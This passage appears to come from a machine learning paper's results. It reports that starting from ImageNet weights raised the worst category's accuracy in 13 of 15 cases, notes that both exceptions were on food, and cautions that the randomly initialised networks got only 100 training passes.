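Although an ImageNet encoder's features are uneven, starting from ImageNet weights rather than random ones raised the worst category's accuracy in 13 of 15 cases across the three sizes. Both exceptions were on food. The networks trained from random weights had only 100 passes through mostly small datasets, so longer training might have helped them.
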